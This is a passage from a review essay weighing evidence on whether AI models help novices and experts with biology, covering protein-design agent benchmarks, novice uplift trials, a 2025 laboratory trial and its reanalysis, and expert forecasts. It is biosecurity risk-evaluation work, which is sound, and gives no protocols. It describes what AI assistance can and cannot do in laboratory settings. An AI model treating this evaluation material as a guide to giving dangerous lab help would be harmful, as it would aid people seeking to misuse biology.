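The study's limits could make the agents look either more or less capable than they are. Lee and colleagues installed the programs in advance, so the agents did not have to do a task that beginners often fail. But each agent got only one set of instructions, and a person watching it work could have corrected many of its mistakes. The study had no human comparison group and did not check whether the designed proteins would work. It found little difference between open and closed models, but the tasks were too easy to reveal one.

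*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a longer project, redesigning a protein on a computer. It divided the project into a planning task and eight steps, and gave agents the correct results of earlier steps where needed. Seven of the 15 models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused every task. Eleven experts in protein design did three of the tasks. The table shows the experts' average scores and those of the two best models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

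| | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the whole project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Choosing the programs | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Running a design program | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Picking the best designs from the output | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Devising a design strategy | not tested | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The models were excellent at choosing programs but poor at deciding what to change in the protein, which requires combining evidence from the literature with an understanding of how the protein works. The experts may have scored low on planning partly because of the one-hour limit and because a language model graded each plan on completeness.

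Some of the weaker models evidently failed for reasons unrelated to biology. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 often stopped before doing the work. Excluding those runs raises their scores for running the design program from 0.48 to 0.96 and from 0.29 to 0.97, respectively. That is as good as the experts' performance, but only a few runs remain. GPT-OSS 120B was the best model at identifying the parts of the protein that must stay unchanged, apparently from memory, but it scored zero at running the design program. A question-and-answer test would not have revealed this weakness.

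Small improvements in reliability can greatly increase the chance of completing a long task. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of completing all eight steps by multiplying their success rates. Gemini 3 Pro completed four steps perfectly every time and the other four in 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% of attempts, so its estimated chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 3%. If a later model raised each of those four rates to 80%, the chance would be about 41%. This is another way steady general progress could look like a sudden leap in biology.

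Another RAND study, by Brady and colleagues, found a clear difference between older and newer models. According to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, agents running on eight models had to design DNA for a simulated laboratory DNA synthesizer. Models released before GPT-5, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, consistently made the same small mistake, which would have ruined the result. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably avoided it.

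This is some of the most direct evidence that newer general models do better at practical biology. But a few lines of code would have fixed the older models' mistake, so the models probably differed less in understanding than in results. An o3 agent also produced one design that worked in a real laboratory. It was for a harmless fluorescent protein, and bacteria carrying the DNA glowed green. As in the other agent studies, refusals limit what the results can show, because several models refused every request involving a virus.

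### General models and specialised tools

Many AI models are built for a single kind of biological problem, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers used to separate the risks of these specialised models from those of chatbots. They expected chatbots to "raise the floor" by helping novices, and specialised models to "raise the ceiling" by letting experts design things they otherwise couldn't. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that coding agents blur this division. An agent can run a specialised model for someone who doesn't know how, and can help an expert test far more designs. It may also help people modify such models or build new ones, since that is mostly software engineering. In a small case study, an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to retrain a specialised model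 in a weekend. Similar work had earlier taken an expert several weeks, but the engineer could use training code that other researchers had published since then, so the agent may not account for all of the difference.

If the argument is right, Peppin and colleagues overlook part of the risk when they advise concentrating on specialised models, because progress in general models determines how many people can use the specialised ones.

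Specialised programs can still outperform general language models at the tasks they were built for. *VibeProteinBench* (Seo, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared general language models with specialised models on protein tasks. Without tools, the highest pass rates among the general models were 82.6% for recognising a protein's properties and 14.8% for designing a new protein. Access to tools raised these to 84.8% and 23.8%. Two programs built to design proteins that attach to a chosen target beat all the language models on tasks of that kind, but the better one passed only 36.7% of them. Other software judged all the designs, so these figures do not show which proteins would work in a laboratory.

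This doesn't refute Righetti and colleagues, because their argument requires an agent to operate the best tool, not to outperform it. The agents' poor use of the tools they had counts against the argument more. In 55% of attempts, they submitted a protein without checking its predicted structure. acribbs, in *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, describes a similar finding from another field of biology, where agents often chose the right tools and then gave answers that the data did not support. Access to a tool helps a novice less if they can't tell when the agent has skipped a check.

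Agents do better when someone has prepared the tools for them. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) describes a language model that operates Rosetta, a long-established protein design program. The agent matched the best purpose-built models on one standard task and beat human experts at designs using unusual building blocks. The researchers had to build an environment that turned Rosetta's complicated commands into simple actions, because careful instructions to the model were not enough. Some of the expertise therefore moved from the user to whoever built the environment.

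That preparation may be getting less important. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), which draws on expert interviews, reports that general coding agents now make biological software more accessible than dedicated scientific agents did in mid-2025. It adds that purpose-built tools still outperform large, broad models on specific tasks, but its example compares two kinds of model trained on DNA rather than a specialised tool and a chatbot. A closer comparison is between GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built for the life sciences, and the general model GPT-5.4. NTI reports that GPT-Rosalind did better on six of eleven tasks in a biology benchmark.

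Building better specialised models may depend more on data than on coding. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The protein structures it was trained on took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. They think data may be a strong bottleneck but are uncertain how far this holds for other biological problems. Where data is the bottleneck, better coding agents would let more people use the existing tools but would not make the tools much more capable.

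## Novices with language models on written and computer tasks

A model that answers biology questions well helps a novice only if the novice can get good answers from it and recognise them. The data company Scale AI ran a trial with SecureBio to test whether models help novices, which Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026. Unlike RAND and OpenAI in 2024, they found a large and clearly significant benefit, though not on every task.

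### Two groups of novices

The trial had 57 participants. Ten answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Most had studied subjects such as English, film, sociology and psychology, although two had studied computing. They alternated between working with models and working with only the internet, so the trial compared each person with themselves. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. They did the longer computer tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition.

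| Task set | What it covers | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Practical virology | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Everyday laboratory methods | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as reading figures | 28 | 1.5 hours |
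| World Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields | 18 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Computer tasks in biology | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A virology design project in several parts | 1 | 13 hours |

People in the model condition could use several models and compare their answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handled a third of all messages, as well as o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some others. Claude Opus 4 became available when Anthropic released it halfway through the study. Participants could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports. Every half hour they submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since their last submission.

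### From 5% to 17%

The headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, although the paper presents it as a gain in accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, so the odds of a correct answer rose from 5/95, or 0.053, to 17/83, or 0.205. That is a 3.9-fold increase, and rounding in the two percentages can account for the gap between 3.9 and 4.16. A 4.16-fold rise in accuracy would have brought it to about 21%.

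Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with models (17%) as without them (5%). Converting the confidence interval to accuracy, assuming a baseline of exactly 5%, gives 12% to 27% with models, or 2.4 to 5.3 times the baseline. Even a 2.4-fold improvement would be a substantial benefit.

These percentages come from a statistical adjustment for variability, so they are not simple averages of the scores. The scores themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how much the benefit depended on the task:

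| | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 0.051 | 0.277 | +0.226 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | +0.309 | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, designing DNA pieces | 0.167 | 0.778 | +0.611 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | −0.048 | 0.9 |

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. Within ABC-Bench, however, both groups scored zero on the task about screening DNA orders.

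Four of the tests had expert baselines, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On the VCT, the novices scored 0.277 and the experts 0.222. The experts did better only on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, scoring 0.325 against the novices' 0.253. But the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question on these tests, while the experts had only 15 to 30. Novices with models can therefore match experts' scores when given more time, but these results don't show how the two groups would compare with equal time.

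### Models alone often did better

On most of the tests, the best model working alone beat the novices who had models to help them:

| | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 on average |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.107 on average, 0.211 for the best |

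On the molecular biology test, novices scored about half of what they could have scored by copying a strong model's answers. This comparison slightly favors the models because it picks the best one after the results are in, and novices could not know in advance which one to trust. But a gap that large means novices often had a better answer available than the one they submitted.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the models too little. About 83% tried to check what a model had told them, and about half expressed doubt about which of several models was right. Such caution makes sense for people who can judge the answers, but novices who overrule a model often replace a right answer with a wrong one. In this trial, participants who deferred more tended to score higher. Confidence was not a good guide to accuracy either, since participants with models averaged only about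 0.45 on answers they were completely sure of.

A rough calculation shows how this could produce the novices' score. On the full VCT, o3 scored 0.438, and novices without models scored 0.051 in this trial. A novice who submitted o3's answer to 58% of the questions and their own answer to the rest, without being able to tell when o3 was right, would score 0.58 × 0.438 + 0.42 × 0.051, or about 0.28, which is what the novices with models scored. The participants also used weaker models, so they may have taken more than 58% of their answers from models.

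With GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 0.61, people with the same habits would score about 0.38. Uplift would then rise with the model's ability even if people learned nothing about using it. If they also learned to trust the model more, they could score up to 0.61 without any improvement in the model. Scale AI similarly concludes in its summary of the trial that the risk depends on how well people work with a model as well as on the model's capability.

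Humanity's Last Exam seems to be an exception, since novices with models beat even the best model alone. The researchers think that going back and forth with a model may be especially useful on open-ended problems. The evidence for this is thin, because on 18 questions the lead over the best model is little more than one correct answer. A few participants also found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

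### The long virology task

Long-Form Virology was the most demanding task, and the only one on which models gave no overall benefit. The internet-only group scored 0.582 and the group with models scored 0.534, but the difference was not significant. People with models did better on one of the six parts and worse on three.

The researchers' main explanation is that they gave every participant the key scientific paper. Models are good at finding the right source, so supplying it removed much of their advantage and left participants to interpret the paper. This seems plausible, and it would also help explain how people with only the internet scored more than half marks on such a demanding task. It implies that models helped novices more with finding a difficult source than with understanding one.

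The researchers mention two other problems. The instructions for the last part accidentally left out a section that accounted for three of its ten grading criteria, so they graded people on the other seven. That affects comparisons between people and models, but it can't explain the result for the novices, because both groups of novices had the same instructions. The models also refused some requests. When the researchers ran four models on the task without a human user, two refused most or all of it.

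About 15 people did the task, seven or eight in each condition. With groups that small, the trial could have missed a sizeable benefit, so the result is better read as uncertain than as evidence that models don't help with long projects.

### Objections to the trial

The trial's small sample is a weakness. It had about half as many participants as the median of 110 across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people who ran them. Six of the trial's eight task sets also depend on the same ten people. Two participants answered each VCT question, so if one had models and the other did not, the scores correspond to roughly 17 right answers against 3. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, but a sample of ten gives little information about how much novices in general differ. Alternating the conditions at least prevents the result from depending on which group happened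 to get the abler people.

*Novice Uplift*, a critical blog post about the trial, objects that 17% is still a low level of competence. That is true, though all-or-nothing scoring makes the novices look less competent than they are. If all the VCT's questions had five statements, a score of 0.277 would mean judging about 77% of the statements correctly, and 0.051 would mean about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that gives credit for nearly correct answers, and novices with models scored higher on it at every half-hourly check.

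The blog post also argues that generous time limits, more than better models, explain why this trial found a larger benefit than earlier ones. The results do not fit this explanation well. The 13-hour task showed no benefit, tests with a 90-minute limit showed large benefits, and RAND had given its teams seven weeks.

The available models changed during the study, a common problem in such trials. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed likened it to "comparing apples and oranges." The change probably mattered little here, because only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4 and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. But the trial also did not establish whether a stronger model helps people more. Participants mixed models freely, so the 4.16 figure reflects access to the whole set and cannot be matched to one model's general capability score.

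The researchers logged all use of their own platform but could not rule out that internet-only participants cheated by using models elsewhere. They consider it unlikely, because most of the people answering the written questions were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for good results. Any cheating would have made the benefit of models look smaller. The lack of a bonus could have made it look larger, by giving people without models little reason to keep struggling through papers they didn't understand. Participants also knew when they had a model, and their expectations may have affected how hard they tried.

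The most widely repeated finding after the headline result is that 89.6% of participants with models had no difficulty with safeguards, meaning that their written comments gave no sign of any. *Novice Uplift* points out that most of the questions were too harmless to trigger a refusal, so the figure is little evidence of how well safeguards work. This helps in measuring ability, because refusals are unlikely to have lowered the novices' scores outside the long virology task.

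Nobody in the trial did any laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, compares the results with those of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and concludes that the intellectual obstacles are falling faster than the physical ones. It adds that researchers have hardly studied what happens when a novice designs an experiment with a model but trained staff or an automated laboratory carries it out.

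### Protocols and plans

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar benefit when it asked people without expertise to write a virology laboratory protocol. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is also an odds ratio, and the institute's report does not give the underlying success rates. The same ratio could mean that models raised the success rate from 5% to about 20%, a fourfold increase, or from 40% to about 76%, which is less than double.

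A much larger trial found no comparable benefit. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested a model its developer had not yet released. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They had 527 people write plans for fictional attacks. The 139 who worked on biology had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field.

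One group of 45 participants wrote a biology plan with only the internet and revised it the next day with the model. A second group of 45 had only the internet, and a third group of 49 had the model from the start. This design allowed comparisons between plans written with and without the model, and between the first group's plans before and after revision. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

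Gupta and colleagues counted a benefit as material only if, in both comparisons, it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. Biology did not meet this standard on any measure and showed the least benefit of the four fields. Only the radiological plans met it. The standard is strict, since a model that helped people write a plan but added little to a finished one would fail. The researchers also used the Bonferroni correction, which Marcus had criticised in OpenAI's trial. But an uncorrected test comparing 49 plans with 90 would usually detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so this null result is far more informative than RAND's, which came from twelve teams.

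Gupta and colleagues infer from the differences between fields that general benchmarks alone cannot predict how much a model will help, but their data support a narrower conclusion. They tested only one model, so they could not see whether a more capable one would have helped more. The scenarios and participants also differed between fields, not just the model's knowledge.

The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as the age of the model. Models did not demonstrably help with open-ended biological attack plans in RAND's 2023 test or in the 2026 paper. They helped a great deal with questions with definite answers and with a single protocol. A plan's weakest part limits its quality, so better answers to some of the questions it raises may not improve it much. On questions with definite answers, the benefit appears to have grown from a slight and disputed gain with GPT-4 to a large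 one with the models of mid-2025. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with different questions and participants, so it is unknown how much of the growth came from better models.

### Does assistance arrive in stages?

A small experiment with trained biologists suggests that a model may hold useful knowledge for some time before most people can extract it. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, gave 12 people with graduate training in biology one hour to predict the consequences of a hypothetical development. Specialists had analysed the development at length, but their report was not yet public, so neither the participants nor the models could have seen it. Ten participants used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two used only web search.

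The model gave no benefit. Its users averaged 28.5 points out of 100 and the two people without it averaged 43.5, but the difference was not significant. An old magazine article on a related subject, graded the same way, scored 36.

Esvelt, who had helped write the report, then questioned the model himself while trying not to reveal anything that would earn points. This time it scored 80. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from the same developer, scored 5 when he questioned it the same way.

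The participants had mostly accepted a mistaken claim that Sonnet made early on. Esvelt asked the model for examples and explanations and told it to reconsider, whether or not it had been right. Deferring to the model hurt these biologists, but it seems to have helped the novices in the later trial. The difference is probably in the model's first answer, since deferring helps when that answer is usually better than the user's own. As models improve, that should be true for more questions and more users.

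Esvelt proposes four stages in how useful models are for analyzing a given threat. At first, nobody can get a correct analysis from a model. Next, an expert who already knows the answer can get one, then an expert who does not know it, and eventually someone without training. If this is right, trials that test only one kind of user could find no benefit from several generations of models and then a large benefit from the next.

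The evidence for the stages is weak. A comparison group of two people cannot show that the model was useless, and the experiment covered only one subject. Sonnet itself extracted the relevant passages from the answers and graded them. Esvelt could not be sure he had given both models equally little help. He calls the work a case study, expects gradual changes more than distinct steps, and notes that a new model might skip a stage.

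If uplift came in stages, that would be evidence against a smooth rise, but not against a link with general capability. The curve Epoch AI uses for benchmarks can produce stages if a task is harder for a model when its user knows less. For example, with a slope of 0.15, a task might have a difficulty of 130 when an informed expert asks the questions and 150 when an uninformed one does. A model with a capability of 130 would then succeed 50% of the time for the informed expert and 5% of the time for the uninformed one. At a capability of 150, the figures would be 95% and 50%. As the model steadily improved, each kind of user would see little benefit at first and then a rapid gain.

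Testing this would require giving the same problem to similar users with a series of increasingly capable models. Esvelt had no example of a model at either of the last two stages. The original problem can no longer provide one, because the specialists' report is now public and the answer may be in newer models' training data.

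## The laboratory trial of 2025 and its reanalysis

When Brent and McKelvey disagreed with Peppin and colleagues about whether a lack of laboratory skill would stop beginners, neither side could cite a controlled trial. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to meet a set of goals. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 and found that models made no clear difference to how many novices finished. That same month, Zhang and colleagues reported that models greatly improved novices' answers to written questions.

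### Eight weeks without a teacher

The participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the methods in the trial. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and language models. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

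The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Growing cells, cloning and producing the virus made up the core sequence, which imitates how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself, and the researchers chose unrelated materials for the different tasks so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

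Participants received objectives and safety training, but no protocols or lessons on the equipment. They had to pick their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

The group with models could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. All models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests in public versions, so safeguards should have interfered far less than they did in RAND's 2023 exercise.

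All participants took the same four-hour course on using language models before random assignment. Firewalls then blocked the internet-only group's access to models and to AI summaries in search results. Four of the group's 76 members later reported occasionally using AI tools to study, but excluding these four did not change any conclusion.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected samples labelled with code names and intermixed the two groups' samples before handing them over. The researchers had publicly committed to one main outcome, completing all three core tasks, which avoided the kind of dispute that followed OpenAI's 2024 trial. The Frontier Model Forum paid for part of the work and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

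### What the novices achieved

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

Five people with only the internet and four people with models completed the core sequence. A one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from the models, gave a p-value of 0.759.

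The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, at 13.5 percentage points (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who stay to the end of a trial may differ between the groups in ways that random assignment no longer balances. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, on the grounds that each task was a distinct skill. With the Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used in 2024, the threshold for four tests would be 0.0125, and the difference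 would not be significant.

Because so few people completed the later tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they added after seeing the results. They estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a "typical" task of this kind as people without them. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold, was 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%.

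For the core sequence alone, the same model estimated a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the raw success rates gave a ratio below 1. The model assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so the better results in growing cells and producing the virus raise the estimate. The assumption is sensible, but the core sequence's own results, four successes against five, contribute little to the estimate.

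Hong and colleagues take the upper limit as evidence that a model would not multiply the success rate on a typical task by more than about 2.6. On easier tasks, however, even a substantial benefit can produce a small ratio. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, so even a model that enabled everyone to succeed would have multiplied the success rate by only 1.8.

The researchers also split four of the tasks into smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, all but the final step of molecular cloning. However, the steps are not independent, because if more people in one group start a task, that group will probably be ahead at every later step too. Hong and colleagues allowed for this by analysing the furthest step each person reached, and estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped.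 The models probably helped people get further, particularly by helping them start, even if few reached the end.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for the core sequence:

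| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, usually on subjects outside their own field, came closest. The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it. They expected novices to do well with or without a model, so the ratio between their two forecasts, about 1.3, was the smallest of the three in the table. They therefore badly overestimated novices but were not obviously wrong about uplift. There were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

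The trial was too small to show whether models help a little, but it was large enough to contradict most of these forecasts. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for their success rate. That excludes both the whole sample's forecast of 27% and the superforecasters' 16%. The interval for the internet-only group, about 3% to 14%, includes both forecasts for that group, 8% and 12%. The forecasters' clearest mistake was therefore to overestimate how often people with models would succeed.

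Forecasters had made the opposite mistake about the VCT, where they underestimated how soon a model would match a team of virologists.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey, this time knowing the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though 30 people did not change their estimates and nine raised theirs. For a repeat of the trial with newer models, their median forecast of the success rate in the group with models was 7% if it took place in 2026 and 11% if in 2030. When asked to suppose that a repeat found 25% success with models and 5% without, they put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%.

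Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in METR's essay that the internet-only result is valuable in its own right because people had disagreed strongly about how much novices could do without AI. If a later trial finds that models add, say, 15 percentage points, readers will have a baseline for comparison.

### Why finishing is a poor measure of progress

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. Based on pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Because only 6.6% of the internet-only group succeeded, a trial of that size could detect only a very large effect.

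Suppose models doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives 6.19 × (0.062 + 0.115) / 0.066², or about 250 people in each group. The trial had fewer than a third as many. Active Site makes the same point more simply: one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

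The rarity of an outcome is more of a problem when its chance does not rise in proportion to people's abilities. This is the case for a chain of steps, where the chance of finishing is the product of the chances at each step, as in Cai and colleagues' protein project. The table shows the effect for an invented task with five independent steps.

| Success at each step | Success overall | Expected finishers among 77 people |
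|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 6 |
| 65% | 12% | 9 |
| 70% | 17% | 13 |
| 80% | 33% | 25 |

If a model raised success at every step from 60% to 65%, only three more people out of 77 would finish. If it raised success at only one step, from 60% to 80%, overall success would go from 8% to about 10%, and two more would finish. Raising all five steps to 80% would quadruple the number of finishers. A series of trials that recorded only who finished could therefore show almost no improvement for one or two generations of models and then a sudden jump, even if the help people got at each step had improved steadily.

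Recording each step separately makes small gains easier to detect. A trial that counted only the people who finished all five steps would need about 740 people in each group to detect the improvement from 60% to 65%. A trial that recorded each step would need about 230 in each group, if everyone attempted all five steps and the results were independent. For this reason, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends letting people attempt each part of a procedure even if they failed the previous one.

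The Boston trial only partly followed that advice. Participants could try cloning without having grown cells successfully, but they could not try to produce the virus until they had. They also chose how to divide their time, and they could not start the RNA measurement task until session 23. A low success rate on a late task may therefore mean that participants ran out of time, so the results do not show how hard each task would be on its own.

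The real tasks were not independent either. Multiplying the internet-only group's success rates for the three core tasks gives 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12, or about 1%, which is one person out of 76. Five people completed the sequence, so those who succeeded at one task were much more likely than others to succeed at the next. Some novices were evidently more persistent or generally better at laboratory work. With so few finishers, the result depended a good deal on which group those people happened to be assigned to.

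### Wrong advice

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial for which they read participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They began with molecular cloning, the only task on which the group with models did worse. Cloning starts at a computer, where people have to choose the right materials and a method for combining them, and a language model should be most useful at this stage.

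The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several items, only a few of which were right. Since only 12 people went on to complete the task, the count made the hands-on work seem to be the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

| People in the group with models | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
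|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | not counted | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

By this count, 31 of the 60 went wrong before the handwork could have succeeded, and 17 afterwards. The success rate for the handwork rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that wrong advice from the models partly explains why they helped so little. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, had already noted that the models often recommended the wrong materials, and that people with models made their first requests sooner than the internet-only group but were correct about as often. The reanalysis shows that wrong advice was a much larger problem than the original count suggested.

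If perfect advice had led all 60 to choose the right materials and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 of the 77 people in the group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. That estimate is optimistic, because people who found the right materials despite unreliable advice were probably more careful or knew more biology, and may also have been better at the handwork. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate "could be as high as" 41%. Even if the estimate were right, a repeat of the trial with the same number of people would find a significant difference in cloning only about six times in ten.

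The counts also cover only the group with models. Just 14 of the 76 people in the internet-only group completed the task, so failure was common even with no model. Without the same counts for that group, it is hard to tell whether the models caused mistakes that people would otherwise have avoided or just failed to prevent mistakes that beginners commonly make. These two explanations would lead to different expectations about better models.

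Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they handle badly written questions much better. Both changes matter for novices. Beginners often don't know which details to mention, so a model that can infer what they meant, or request clarification, should be more useful to them even if it is no better at biology. The researchers suggest that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift.

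That is plausible, and it is direct evidence that the advice has improved from one generation to the next. But putting old questions to a new model cannot show what would have happened in the laboratory. Someone who got better advice at the start would have asked different questions afterwards, and some of those might have exposed mistakes that nobody has tested for. The person would also have had to believe the advice. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices using models often did worse than the models alone, so users may not accept an answer even when it is correct.

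This kind of comparison can also make new models look better than they are. If researchers choose questions because the old models got them wrong, almost any other model will do better on them, just as students picked for bad results in one exam tend to improve in the next. A fair comparison would also include questions the old models got right, to check whether the new ones ever do worse.

Writing about AI safety tests in general, the biochemist Steph Batalis explains in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) that a model's ability to find errors planted in published protocols does not show that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. The two abilities may overlap, but the second needs its own evidence. Here that would mean having new novices do the same tasks with newer models.

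### Two other laboratory studies

Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran an earlier and much smaller trial, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to get harmless bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a protein from it. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

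| | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Tests confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

All three rows favour ChatGPT, but with groups of five they are very weak evidence. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people would have finished on the first attempt anyway, chance would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about one time in four. The laboratory's experts also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers call the work a pilot study and say only that its results are consistent with uplift.

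The researchers' observations are more useful than the numbers. While preparing the trial, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants found the spoken instructions distracting and went back to text. The o1 model, used with its research mode, did not seem to have the red-button problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Neither fault would show up in a score on written questions.

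In December 2025 OpenAI reported an experiment in which scientists carried out GPT-5's suggestions and made a harmless cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) presents the result as an early sign that models can speed up science. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up.

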